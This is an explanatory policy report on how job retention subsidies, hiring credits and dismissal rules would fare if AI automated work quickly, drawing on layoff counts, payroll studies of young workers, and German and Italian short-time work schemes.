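# Job retention subsidies, hiring credits and dismissal restrictions when automation is fast

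## What short-time work, hiring credits and dismissal rules do

When employers need fewer workers, a government can try to protect employment in three ways. It can pay employers to keep their staff on reduced hours (short-time work), pay them to take on new people (hiring credits), or make dismissal slow, expensive or unlawful (dismissal restrictions, which economists call employment protection legislation).

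Short-time work grew out of work-sharing in the Great Depression, and Belgium, France, Germany and Italy all had state schemes by the late 1940s, according to the review *Theory and Empirics of Short-Time Work* (Bermudez, Dejemeppe and Tarullo, 2023). Use of these schemes peaked in the COVID-19 pandemic. By May 2020 they supported about 50 million jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which was about ten times as many as in the 2008–09 financial crisis (OECD, *Job retention schemes during the COVID‑19 lockdown and beyond*). Almost all of this experience comes from slumps in which work disappeared and then returned. If artificial intelligence takes over work permanently, quickly and in many sectors at once, employers' incentives will be different, and schemes that saved jobs in 2009 or 2020 may save very few.

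### How each instrument works

Under short-time work, a firm whose sales have dropped applies to a public agency with evidence of the drop. If the agency agrees, the firm cuts hours and pays wages only for hours worked, while the state replaces a percentage of the lost pay, usually up to a cap. The firm normally pays workers this money and then claims it back from the state. Workers remain employees throughout. Germany's Kurzarbeit and Italy's Cassa Integrazione are the best-known schemes. When hours fall to zero or nearly so, this is called a furlough, the form the United Kingdom chose in 2020. About half the American states also run short-time schemes, but allow only cuts of between 10 and 60 per cent.

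Short-time work schemes are usually funded by social insurance contributions from the firms and workers they cover, plus an extra charge on firms that use them (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre 2022, *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs During Recessions?*). In Belgium and Italy the charge rises with a firm's past use, which economists call experience rating, though both countries suspended it during the pandemic. Some countries forbid firms to dismiss people while they receive the subsidy, and some exclude workers on temporary contracts.

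A wage subsidy is less targeted than short-time work, since the state pays part of the wage bill even for hours that people work. The OECD calculated that when an average earner's hours fell by 30 per cent in 2020, the firm's labour cost also fell by 30 per cent in most countries with short-time work. It fell by 70 per cent in Australia and New Zealand and by 100 per cent in Canada, which all ran wage subsidies. Short-time work, furlough and wage subsidies together make up job retention subsidies, and all of them depend on the firm keeping someone it already employs.

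Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, on the economics site VoxEU, define a hiring credit as a subsidy to a new job for a limited period at its start. They study a French scheme that ran from December 2008 to the end of 2009. The state covered employers' social contributions on new hires if the firm had fewer than ten employees, the contract ran for at least a month and the wage was below 1.6 times the minimum. This cut the cost of a full-time worker by 12 per cent at the minimum wage and by 4 per cent at a wage 30 per cent higher. The employer filled in a one-page form for each hire, and the public employment service refunded the contributions every quarter. Firms did not have to grow to qualify, so a shop could also claim for replacing an assistant who had quit.

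The main American example, the Work Opportunity Tax Credit, has a narrower purpose. Employers could claim it for hiring from groups with particular trouble finding work, including the long-term unemployed and people on food assistance (IRS, *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit is available until the end of 2025*, 2025). The credit makes employers more likely to choose those applicants over others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit* states outright that it is not meant to add jobs.

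Dismissal restrictions take effect when a firm decides to end a contract, and they cost the state little directly because the employer pays. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, a chapter of the OECD's yearly survey of labour markets, sorts the rules into four groups: the steps a firm must take before giving notice; the length of notice and amount of severance pay; what counts as unfair dismissal; and how easily a worker can enforce the rules on unfair dismissal. For someone with four years in the job, notice averages 1.3 months across 36 OECD countries, and severance pay averages another 1.1 months' wages. Together they range from nothing in the United States to six months' pay in Türkiye. Dismissing many people at once is usually harder. Most countries then require the firm to consult a third party or obtain permission, and the average wait before it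 can give notice rises from 9 days to 30.

Dismissal rules mainly protect people on open-ended contracts. In most countries, employers can let a fixed-term contract lapse on its end date at little or no cost. Governments occasionally ban dismissals, as Italy and Türkiye did for a time during the pandemic, according to an OECD policy brief. They can also make firms pay a layoff tax for each dismissal. Unlike severance pay, this tax goes to the state, not the worker.

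### The employer's decision

All of these measures act on the same two choices. An employer keeps a worker if

output − wage + subsidy + value of having the worker later > − dismissal cost

and hires one if

output − wage + credit > expected cost of a later dismissal.

Output is the value of the person's work to the firm, the wage is everything the firm spends on employing them, and all the sums must cover the same period. The dismissal cost has a minus sign because the firm loses that money if it lets the person go, so it compares that loss with the loss from keeping them. The expected cost in the hiring rule is the dismissal cost multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For instance, a one-in-four chance of a 9,600 bill counts as 2,400 against every candidate. A law that makes a firm slower to dismiss therefore also makes it slower to hire. Georgieff cites many studies that find both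 effects, along with fewer people quitting.

By keeping a worker it will need later, a firm avoids recruiting and training a replacement and retains what the worker knows about its machines and customers. This is why firms hoard labour, which means keeping more people than current output needs. For example, a furniture maker with half its usual orders might keep all its carpenters through the winter because it expects to need them in spring.

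Suppose a worker costs 4,000 a month. In case A, demand falls for six months and then returns. In case B, software can permanently do the work for 1,000 a month, so replacing the worker saves 3,000 a month.

Suppose that in case A half the work disappears during the slump, so the worker produces 2,000 a month. Keeping her on full pay loses the firm 12,000 over the six months. If finding and training a successor would cost 8,000, dismissing her saves the firm 4,000, and it will let her go where dismissal is free. Short-time work can prevent this if the state takes over the cost of the idle hours. The 12,000 loss then disappears, and she returns to full hours when orders recover. Dismissal costs can also prevent it. Notice and severance at the OECD average come to 2.4 months' pay, or 9,600 if she does no useful work during her notice, which is more than the 4,000 saving. A hiring credit doesn't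 help her while the firm is cutting back, and could in principle reward it for dismissing her now and hiring someone cheaper later.

In case B her output is worth only 1,000 a month to the firm, because software can do the same work for that price. Keeping her loses the firm 3,000 a month indefinitely, and having her available later is worth nothing. A credit of 1,000 a month leaves a gap of 2,000, so the firm still buys the software. Closing the gap would take 3,000 a month indefinitely, and more if the software got cheaper. Short-time work would pay for idle time with no return to work afterwards. A dismissal cost of 9,600 equals a little over three months of savings, so it may delay the change but is unlikely to prevent it.

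A credit could still help her in case B if it went to a different employer, one with work that software does not do.

### Where the money goes astray

Deadweight is money spent subsidising jobs that would have existed anyway, as when the state pays a bakery to hire an assistant it was already going to hire. The American hiring tax credit is a current example. It lapsed at the end of 2025, and in October 2026 more than 470 business organisations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress to restore it retroactively to 1 January 2026. Some employers may have hired in the hope of a renewal, but much of the backdated money would subsidise hires already made.

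How much deadweight a subsidy produces depends largely on what an employer must do to get it. General wage subsidies produce a lot because a firm can claim for its whole payroll. Hiring subsidies produce less, according to IZA World of Labor's *Can hiring subsidies benefit the unemployed?*. This is probably because they cover only new hires. Short-time work discourages unneeded claims because a firm must cut hours to get the money, which a busy firm has little wish to do. Giupponi and colleagues report that the firms that used it in Italy and Switzerland in the recession after 2008 were mostly ones that a shock had hit.

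Displacement is the loss of jobs at employers outside the scheme. For example, a café with a subsidised waiter undercuts the one across the street, which then lets a waiter go. Economists use the word differently. *Displacement effects of active labour market policy* (1999) defines it broadly, as any change in employment elsewhere that a programme causes, and notes that in theory the change could be a gain. Bermudez and colleagues use it to mean preserving jobs that have no future.

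That second problem concerns reallocation, the movement of workers from shrinking employers or sectors to growing ones. For example, a typist might leave a law firm's shrinking typing pool for a hospital admissions desk. If the state pays the law firm to keep her on short hours, she has less reason to leave, and the hospital has a harder time filling the post. This does little harm in a six-month slump, because the typing work will return. If the work is gone permanently, the subsidy delays a move she will have to make anyway until she is older and her skills are more outdated.

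The instruments also differ in whether they help incumbents, who already hold the jobs concerned, or entrants, who are looking for a first or a new job. Short-time work and dismissal rules protect a claims clerk with twenty years at an insurer, while a hiring credit helps a graduate who would like to join her department. The distinction matters a good deal in case B, because an insurer that cannot easily dismiss its clerks can still automate by never replacing those who leave. Every incumbent then keeps her job, but the graduate finds no vacancy, and dismissal rules cannot prevent this because nobody is dismissed.

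### Why a state would intervene, and the alternative

A firm already has a reason to keep a worker if doing so pays off in the long run, so a government needs some ground for thinking that firms dismiss too many people. Economists offer three. First, a firm may know that it will want its staff back but lack the money to pay them in the meantime. A study by Giroud and Mueller, cited by Giupponi and colleagues, found that American firms that entered the recession after 2008 with more debt cut more jobs in response to a fall in consumer demand. Second, wages rarely fall, even when a temporary cut would suit both sides better than a dismissal. The cut would often have to be large, and employers fear for morale and expect people to quit. Surveys of American workers that Bermudez and colleagues describe suggest that many would accept lower pay to save their jobs, and that employers seldom raise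 the idea. Third, the public bears part of the cost of a dismissal. If a dismissed worker draws 1,600 a month in benefits and stops paying 1,000 in taxes and contributions, public finances are 2,600 a month worse off until she finds another job, and the employer has no financial reason to consider that loss unless a law creates one.

The first two arguments mostly don't apply in case B. The firm is not short of cash, since it is about to save 3,000 a month, and the worker would have to accept a quarter of her old wage to match the cost of the software. The cost to the public remains, and it grows if many people lose the same kind of job at once and search for longer. That cost is a much stronger reason to charge the firm for part of it, or to spend money on the worker's next job, than to pay for her to stay idle in the old one.

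Governments usually have unemployment insurance whatever they decide about the three instruments, so it is the alternative to judge them against. It protects the worker's income but not the job. The worker claims it after the dismissal, draws it for a limited time and usually has to look for work. In most countries it replaces less of her pay than short-time work at zero hours would. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the share of working-age Americans on unemployment benefits jumped from about 2 to 12 per cent, while in the four largest European economies more than 16 per cent of working-age people were on short-time work.

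Short-time work and unemployment insurance also reach different people. Giupponi and colleagues analysed German survey data from the pandemic and found that short-time work went mostly to better-paid insiders, and unemployment insurance mostly to younger and less educated workers with less to fall back on. They conclude that a country should have both, with short-time work for large temporary shocks and unemployment insurance for shocks that turn out to last. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, a bill that four Democratic senators put forward in October 2026, roughly follows that pattern. It would require every American state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and it has separate provisions on short-time work and on a "transition wage" for people who retrain.

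## Finding out what kind of job loss it is

Short-time work would save the worker's job in case A and achieve nothing in case B, so before spending any money, a government needs to know whether the work will come back. It also needs to know whether employers are dismissing people or simply not hiring, because short-time work and dismissal rules protect only people who already have jobs, and how many sectors are cutting jobs at once, because a clerk laid off by an insurer can move to a hospital only if the hospital is hiring.

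To judge whether work will return, an adviser can compare output with hours worked. In a slump both fall, as when a furniture maker sells fewer chairs and needs fewer hours from its carpenters. If an insurer settles as many claims as before with a third fewer clerk hours, software has probably taken over part of the clerks' work, and a recovery in sales won't bring it back. A slump and automation can also overlap. A firm may install software during a quiet winter and find in spring that it needs only half the people it kept.

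### How fast is fast?

People leave jobs all the time because they retire, move away or find something better, so an employer that needs fewer people can shrink by not replacing those who leave. If 10 per cent of the staff leave each year, a firm of 1,000 that replaces nobody has 900 people after one year, 810 after two and 729 after three. Its headcount has fallen 27 per cent in three years without any dismissals. In general, if a share q of the staff leaves each year and nobody is replaced, a share (1 − q)^t remains after t years.

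Job loss can be called fast when jobs disappear faster than workers normally leave them. If a firm's need for staff falls by 8 per cent a year and 10 per cent of its staff leave, it doesn't need to dismiss anyone and still has a few vacancies to fill. If its need falls by 25 per cent, departures cover 10 points of that and the firm has to dismiss another 15 per cent of its staff.

Policies that protect current employees don't help the 271 people who would otherwise hold those jobs after three years, and layoff counts leave these people out.

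The threshold varies between employers. A call centre that loses 30 per cent of its staff each year can halve in two years without a dismissal, while an insurer that loses 5 per cent would need more than thirteen. It also varies over time, because people hold on to their jobs when vacancies are scarce. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, found that both hiring and separation rates had fallen since 2022 at every age. If the leaving rate drops from 10 to 6 per cent a year, a firm that stops replacing leavers shrinks by 17 per cent in three years instead of 27, and it must dismiss the difference if it needs the full 27. So a pace of automation that causes no dismissals in a good labour market can cause many in a bad one.

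### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, records the job cuts that American employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) recorded 54,694 such cuts in the same months of 2025, about 5 per cent of the total. The share rose partly because cuts for other reasons roughly halved. Total announced cuts fell 41 per cent to 692,510, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*.

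CFi.CN puts the total since 2023, when Challenger began to track AI as a reason, at 214,218. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has in recent years counted more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month. The AI count also varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May (CME Group, 2026), at most about 1,300 in October, and 20,992 in November. Two months account for 42 per cent of the year's total, so a handful of large announcements can change it substantially.

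Some announced cuts never become dismissals. CME Group warns that the report does not separate cuts planned for the near term from later ones. In November Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly through automation. If 10 per cent of those workers left each year and were not replaced, the workforce would shrink by 34 per cent in four years, so the company might not have to dismiss anybody.

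Challenger's figures are more useful for showing where the cuts are spreading. Technology companies still account for 26 per cent of all cuts announced in 2026, but insurers announced 5,711 in November, their highest monthly total on record and just above that of November 2008. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for cuts (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). But only nine of the 30 industries the firm tracks had announced more cuts than a year earlier.

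Employers can overstate AI's part in job losses. A company that hired too many people in a boom, or whose sales are slipping, looks better to investors if it says that AI has made it more efficient. It may also cut staff to pay for data centres and call that an AI layoff, although no software does the work of the people who left. Employers can also understate AI's part, calling cuts it caused a restructuring because they fear bad publicity or a dispute with a union. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed 128,255 American job cuts to restructuring, more than twice as many as they attributed to AI. Laws that make employers disclose AI layoffs change these incentives. An employer that reduces its staff by leaving posts empty has no layoffs to announce.

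I'd put little weight on the totals for that reason. A better test is whether the employer can identify the work that AI changes. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, want a layoff plan to name that work. A government agency could ask for the same information, plus the hours the work took before and after the change.

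Some employers have reversed job cuts they had attributed to automation. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot had made 45 customer-service jobs unnecessary. The finance workers' union objected that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. Cases like this show that a manager can be wrong about whether the work has gone, but not how often that happens or whether better software will do the work a year later. They matter for the choice of instrument because a worker whose employer wants her back within months was really in case A.

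### Young workers and the jobs nobody advertises

Hiring that never happens is harder to count, and payroll records are the best place to look for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, a rating of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025.

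Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 per cent, against 6 per cent overall. The gap among young workers came from hiring rather than faster dismissals, as separation rates fell at least as much for young people in exposed jobs as for other young workers.

It is less certain that AI caused this, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. Perhaps something else is hurting young graduates, or perhaps graduate work is what AI does best, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The declines are largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks outright, and employment is flat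 or rising where they mainly use it as an aid, which favours AI as the cause.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public American data to compare young workers in exposed industries with young workers elsewhere, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries had lost about 16 per cent on this measure. For the same industries, they found losses of about 15 and 18 per cent in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after. It seems that young people in these industries do badly whenever firms stop recruiting. If that is all that is happening now, hiring will recover by itself.

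In the two earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs. This time they apparently have not, which is unusual for an ordinary slump. Meng and Chen's other source, a household survey, gives a loss of 12 per cent, but only 2 per cent under a different way of averaging, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

Results from other countries mostly point the same way, but more weakly. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that in France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations that AI can most easily do or assist, while contract terminations have also fallen. In Norway, Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono found effects too small to be statistically significant in data going back to 2015, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

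### Inside the firms that adopt AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do in a job, not what an employer uses it for. Denmark has better data because its statistics office surveys firms about their AI use and a register records every wage payment each month. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, estimates the 2021–2022 employment trend of each firm that first reported using AI in 2023. It then measures how far each firm departed from its own trend, compared with similar firms that reported no AI use.

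Employment at the adopters was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole shortfall came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, where employment ended up about 15 per cent below trend. Larger adopters kept total employment on trend but moved jobs out of exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment fell 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others, through reduced hiring, not layoffs. Employment would fall by close to 25 per cent in three years if 10 per cent of workers left each year and none were replaced.

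Bonin and colleagues do not call this the effect of AI, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a plan to stay small. An earlier Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), found much less. It ruled out effects on earnings and hours larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch, and found that employers had reorganised tasks instead. Timing explains only part of the disagreement. The central bank's gap kept widening through 2025, but it had already reached 6 per cent after two years.

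*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found the opposite in the United States. It matched workforce records to data from the payment company Ramp on 21,559 firms' AI spending. The heaviest spenders increased employment by about 10 per cent after adoption and entry-level employment by 12 per cent. Two of the three authors work for Ramp, but a more basic problem is that firms with money to spend on AI were probably going to grow anyway, and some of their growth may have come at the expense of competitors. The Danish comparison accounts better for growth that would have happened anyway because it measures each firm against its own earlier path.

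So far, the drop in hiring at firms that adopt AI has not visibly reduced total employment. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the Danish central bank, took this to mean that people who might have joined those firms had found work elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). *Prompting Change*, a set of conference slides by Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), suggests that AI has spread slowly enough, relative to normal job turnover, for this to happen. Applied to a whole economy, the earlier definition of "fast" would mean that AI removed openings more quickly than other employers could create them.

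The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks AI's effect on American jobs, looks for the same thing in the mix of occupations. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people in the most exposed occupations should shrink. In October 2025 the lab found the mix changing slightly faster than in the past, but the shift had begun before AI came into wide use, and exposure had no visible link to unemployment (reproduced in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025). Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes the same stability in how often people in exposed jobs change occupation and how long they stay unemployed. This is good evidence against mass layoffs but weak evidence about entrants, because 22-to-25-year-olds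 make up less than a tenth of the ADP workforce and even a large fall in their employment barely moves the total.

### Robots in German factories

Young people bore most of the harm from a long period of automation in Germany. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compares local labour markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots, based on the industries each area specialised in. Areas with more exposure lost manufacturing jobs and gained as many in services. Workers who already had factory jobs became more likely to stay with their employer, often by taking on new tasks in the same plant. An earlier version, *Adjusting to Robots*, covers 1994 to 2014 and attributes the whole loss of manufacturing jobs to fewer openings for young people entering work.

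German factories had twenty years to let people retire, and the service sector was growing. Robots were therefore slow in the sense used here, and they affected few sectors. The service sector took in the young Germans whom factories no longer hired, but it includes offices and call centres, so AI could remove that alternative. The German record is reassuring about existing workers when change is slow, but it provides little evidence about faster change.

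### Indicators to watch

Public statistics can't show whether employers stopped recruiting, left vacancies unfilled or ended young people's jobs sooner. Meng and Chen conclude that telling these apart requires employers' own records of recruitment, replacement and separations, linked to AI use measured before those decisions. Denmark has something close to this only because Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI after Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped the questions in 2022. By 2025, 43 per cent of surveyed Danish firms used AI, and Bonin and colleagues no longer consider the rest a credible comparison group, so governments that don't yet survey firms about AI should start soon.

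In the meantime, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes the ADP figures by age and exposure, and a government could build the same dashboard from its own payroll tax records. In late 2026 the American and Danish figures fit the middle column of this table best, although the parallel with past recessions means a government can't yet rule out the first column.

| What to measure | Temporary shock | Persistent and slow | Persistent and fast |
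|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with hours worked | Both fall | Output holds up while hours drift down | Output holds up while hours drop sharply |
| Hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs | Falls, then recovers with sales | Falls and stays low | Nearly stops |
| Dismissals in exposed jobs | Rise, and employers later take some people back | Hardly change | Rise, because cuts outrun the normal leaving rate |
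| Time that people from exposed jobs take to find work | Lengthens, then shortens | Hardly changes | Keeps lengthening |
| Sectors shedding jobs | Those losing sales | A few, while others hire | Too many for the rest to absorb the workers |

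## Setting up short-time work for a temporary slump

Short-time work suits case A, where half of a worker's tasks disappear for six months and then come back. A government designing a scheme has to decide which firms can claim, how much lost pay to replace and for how long, what the employer pays, and how officials check claims. Germany has changed nearly all of these settings during past crises, so its rules are a useful guide. *Kurzarbeitergeld als versicherungsfremde Leistung?* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, describes the standard version of the German scheme.

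### Which firms can claim

A German firm qualifies for short-time work support if its loss of work is temporary and unavoidable and has an economic cause. At least a third of the staff at the site must also lose more than 10 per cent of their gross pay that month. The employment agency pays nothing for workers who have already received notice.

Requiring the slump to be temporary should keep out employers in case B, but often nobody knows at the start which case applies. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) studies Italy's Cassa Integrazione in the years after 2008. Bank of Italy surveys show that Italian firms at first thought the financial crisis would pass quickly, but then the European debt crisis arrived and Italy fell into a second recession. An official who rejected an application in 2009 because the loss was permanent would have had to know something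 the firm did not. The condition can exclude a factory that has announced its closure, but in doubtful cases the scheme has to rely on the time limit and the employer's share of the cost.

To show that a loss of work is unavoidable, a firm must first use up the overtime that employees have banked in working-time accounts. A loss that is normal for the industry or the firm counts as avoidable, so an ice-cream maker can't claim every winter. Building firms have a separate scheme from December to March. Officials decide what is normal, and they can be too strict. Until March 2016, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the agency's instructions let them treat even a one-off loss of work as normal for a firm.

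The one-third rule keeps out firms with a small dip in orders, which would probably have kept everyone anyway. But it also excludes a firm of 90 people where a department of 20 has nothing to do, because 30 people must be on reduced pay. To qualify, the firm would also have to cut the hours of ten colleagues who are busy. Germany lowered the threshold to a single worker in 2009, according to *Short-Time Work* (Brenke, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2011). Many more firms claimed that year than in earlier slumps, but with relatively few short-time workers each. In the pandemic, Germany set the threshold at 10 per cent of staff.

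Under these conditions, the money goes to firms in trouble. In Italy, firms whose accounts and industry suggested a high risk of mass layoffs were 80 per cent more likely to use the scheme. Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Time Work Extensions*, found that German firms using short-time work between 2009 and 2021 had shrunk by 2.8 per cent in the year before they claimed, while other firms had grown by 1.2 per cent. But some of the firms that claim were in decline before the slump began, and a recovery in the wider economy may not help them.

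### How much pay to replace, and for how long

The German state replaces 60 per cent of the net pay a worker loses, or 67 per cent if she has a child. Suppose a childless worker takes home 2,400 euros a month at full hours and 1,400 at half hours. The state pays her 600 of the 1,000 euros she loses, so she receives 2,000 in total, or 83 per cent of her normal pay. At zero hours she would receive 1,440.

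A higher replacement rate protects household spending and gives staff less reason to look for another job while the firm waits for orders. It also makes lost hours less costly to workers and the firm, so the firm may cut hours more than the slump requires. Giupponi and Landais estimate that, counting this response, each euro paid to an Italian worker on short time cost the government about 1.38 euros. Equivalent estimates for unemployment insurance are usually between 1.50 and 2.50 euros. The Italian figure is lower because the scheme also kept people off unemployment benefits. A flat percentage is hardest on low earners, who may not be able to pay the rent out of 60 per cent of their wage. Germany raised the rate in the pandemic but not in 2009.

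The standard German benefit duration is 12 months, up from six before 2016. In exceptional conditions the government can extend it to 24 months without a new law. It has done so for the current industrial slump, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025). The extension ends on 31 December 2026, and the 12-month limit then applies again even to firms that have not used their 24 months, according to *Weisung 202512020 vom 19.12.2025* (2025), an instruction from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, to its staff.

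If a firm stops claiming for a month or more, the break does not count toward its time limit. After three months without a claim, a firm that still meets the conditions gets a new full entitlement. A firm could therefore in principle repeatedly alternate between 12 months on the scheme and three months off.

If the time limit is too short, a sound firm loses support just before its orders return, while too long a limit leaves workers waiting for jobs that are not coming back. About 6 per cent of German firms using short-time work reached the limit between 2009 and 2018, according to *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern*, a statement by the employment agency's research institute (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026). An extension therefore matters to few firms, and these tend to have the longest-lasting problems.

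### What the employer pays

A German employer still owes social insurance contributions on 80 per cent of the pay lost for idle hours, including the half that the worker would normally pay. Brinkmann and colleagues put the contribution rate at 41 per cent, so the employer owes about a third of the lost pay (0.8 × 0.41 = 0.33). The employer also bears the cost of paid holidays and similar items.

In 2009 the state refunded half of the contributions for the first six months of a claim and all of them after that. Brenke and colleagues cite calculations for manufacturing in which an idle hour still cost the employer 35 per cent of its usual labour cost with half refunded, and 24 per cent with everything refunded. By the same arithmetic, it would have cost about 46 per cent with no refund.

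The worker in case A costs 4,000 a month and has lost half her work. Under the standard rules, her idle hours cost the firm 920 a month (46 per cent of 2,000). A six-month slump therefore costs it 5,520, less than the 8,000 it would cost to replace her, so the firm keeps her. A year-long slump would cost 11,040, and the firm would let her go, assuming that dismissal is free. The firm breaks even after nearly nine months, or after more than sixteen if all contributions are refunded.

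The employer's share therefore acts as a second time limit that differs between workers. If replacing a specialist engineer would cost 16,000, the firm would keep her for more than 17 months at the same charge. An official could not set these individual limits because only the firm knows how much it wants each person back.

A high employer share of the cost can keep firms out of the scheme. The German state refunded employers' contributions in full until 1988, but by 1994 employers bore most of the cost. In the downturns of 1996–97 and 2001–04, unemployment rose steeply while the use of short-time work rose relatively little. Brenke and colleagues suggest that the higher cost may be one reason. They note that another possible explanation is that wage agreements had given firms more flexible working hours, so firms needed the scheme less.

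A low employer share can attract firms that could manage without the subsidy, particularly if the government is slow to raise the share again. More than 1.5 million Germans were on short time in May 2009, and Brenke and colleagues estimate that unemployment would otherwise have risen about twice as much. Their estimate uses national figures rather than comparing firms that used the scheme with firms that didn't. The government extended the easier terms in autumn 2010, when recovery was already visible. In February 2011, 150,000 people were still on short time, compared with about 30,000 before the crisis, although employment had reached a record.

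### Checking claims

To be reimbursed, a German employer sends the agency a monthly list of the people on short time, with the hours and pay they lost. The reimbursement stays provisional until an audit at the end of the claim. If the firm has a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), the council must agree to the arrangement before employees' hours change.

Italy required firms to explain their difficulties and submit a recovery plan, but the ministry approved 99.99 per cent of applications, so the plan was a formality. Stricter checks take longer, however, and a firm that is short of cash may dismiss people while it waits for an answer.

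The obvious way to defraud the scheme is to report short hours while staff work normal ones. Giupponi and Landais tested for this using value added, a firm's sales minus the goods and services it buys. If staff had secretly worked normal hours, value added per worker would have stayed the same. It fell by about half, and value added per hour did not change significantly, so the cuts in hours were mostly real.

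| Setting | Germany, standard rules | Germany, 2009 | Italy's main recession programme, before 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible employers | At least a third of staff lose more than 10 per cent of pay | One worker on short hours is enough | Eligible registration code and more than 15 full-time-equivalent staff (50 in parts of retail) |
| Replacement rate | 60 or 67 per cent of lost net pay | The same | About 80 per cent of lost earnings, up to a cap |
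| Benefit duration | 12 months | Up to 24 months | 12 months for a company crisis, 24 for restructuring |
| Employer's charge | All contributions on 80 per cent of lost pay | Half of the contributions for six months, then none | 3 to 4.5 per cent of the subsidy |
| Checks | Monthly records and a final audit | The same | An application with a recovery plan, almost never refused |

### Italy after 2008: jobs saved, then lost

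The effects of short-time work are hard to measure because firms that claim it are already in trouble, so a simple comparison with other firms would make the scheme look harmful. Researchers need to compare claimants with firms that were in similar difficulty but could not use the scheme, and Italy happened to have such firms.

In Italy, a firm's access to short-time work depended partly on its size and partly on a code that the social security administration gave it at registration, under rules from the 1970s. Two firms in the same narrow industry could have different codes for reasons that had little to do with their prospects in 2009. Giupponi and Landais studied firms with 5 to 25 staff. Among firms with eligible codes, they measured the gap in outcomes between those just above 15 staff and those just below. They subtracted the same gap among firms with ineligible codes because Italian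 dismissal law also became stricter at 15 employees.

Firms that used the scheme cut hours per worker by about 40 per cent and had about 45 per cent more employees than they would have had without it. Employment fell at all kinds of firm after 2009, but it fell much less at those on short time, mostly because fewer people left. Hourly wages did not change. Firms on the scheme were also about 10 per cent more likely to survive the following year.

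The scheme favoured workers on open-ended contracts. Their number rose relative to that at comparable firms, while the number on fixed-term contracts fell by about 31 per cent. Firms can let fixed-term contracts lapse, so they have little reason to put those workers on short time.

The scheme raised the chance of survival by about 17 per cent among firms that had less cash than average before the crisis, but made no clear difference to the rest. This supports the argument that some firms would keep their staff if they had the money.

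The firms most likely to claim were often poor candidates, though. Firms in the least productive quarter were almost four times as likely to use the scheme as those in the most productive quarter. They cut hours more deeply, but the scheme added little to their employment and did not improve their chance of surviving. The low fee may have encouraged them, but the programme was bound to attract weak firms because it was also meant for those in severe difficulty.

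Almost all firms used the scheme for exactly 12 months, and its effect on employment disappeared as soon as support ended. During the claim, workers' total income from pay and benefits was about 18 per cent higher than that of similar workers who had been laid off. Two to three years later they were only slightly better off. After three years, workers at high-productivity firms still had a clear advantage, but those at low-productivity firms had none. For these income comparisons, Giupponi and Landais matched workers on age, pay and work history, which is weaker evidence than the comparison based on codes because the firms may have differed in other ways.

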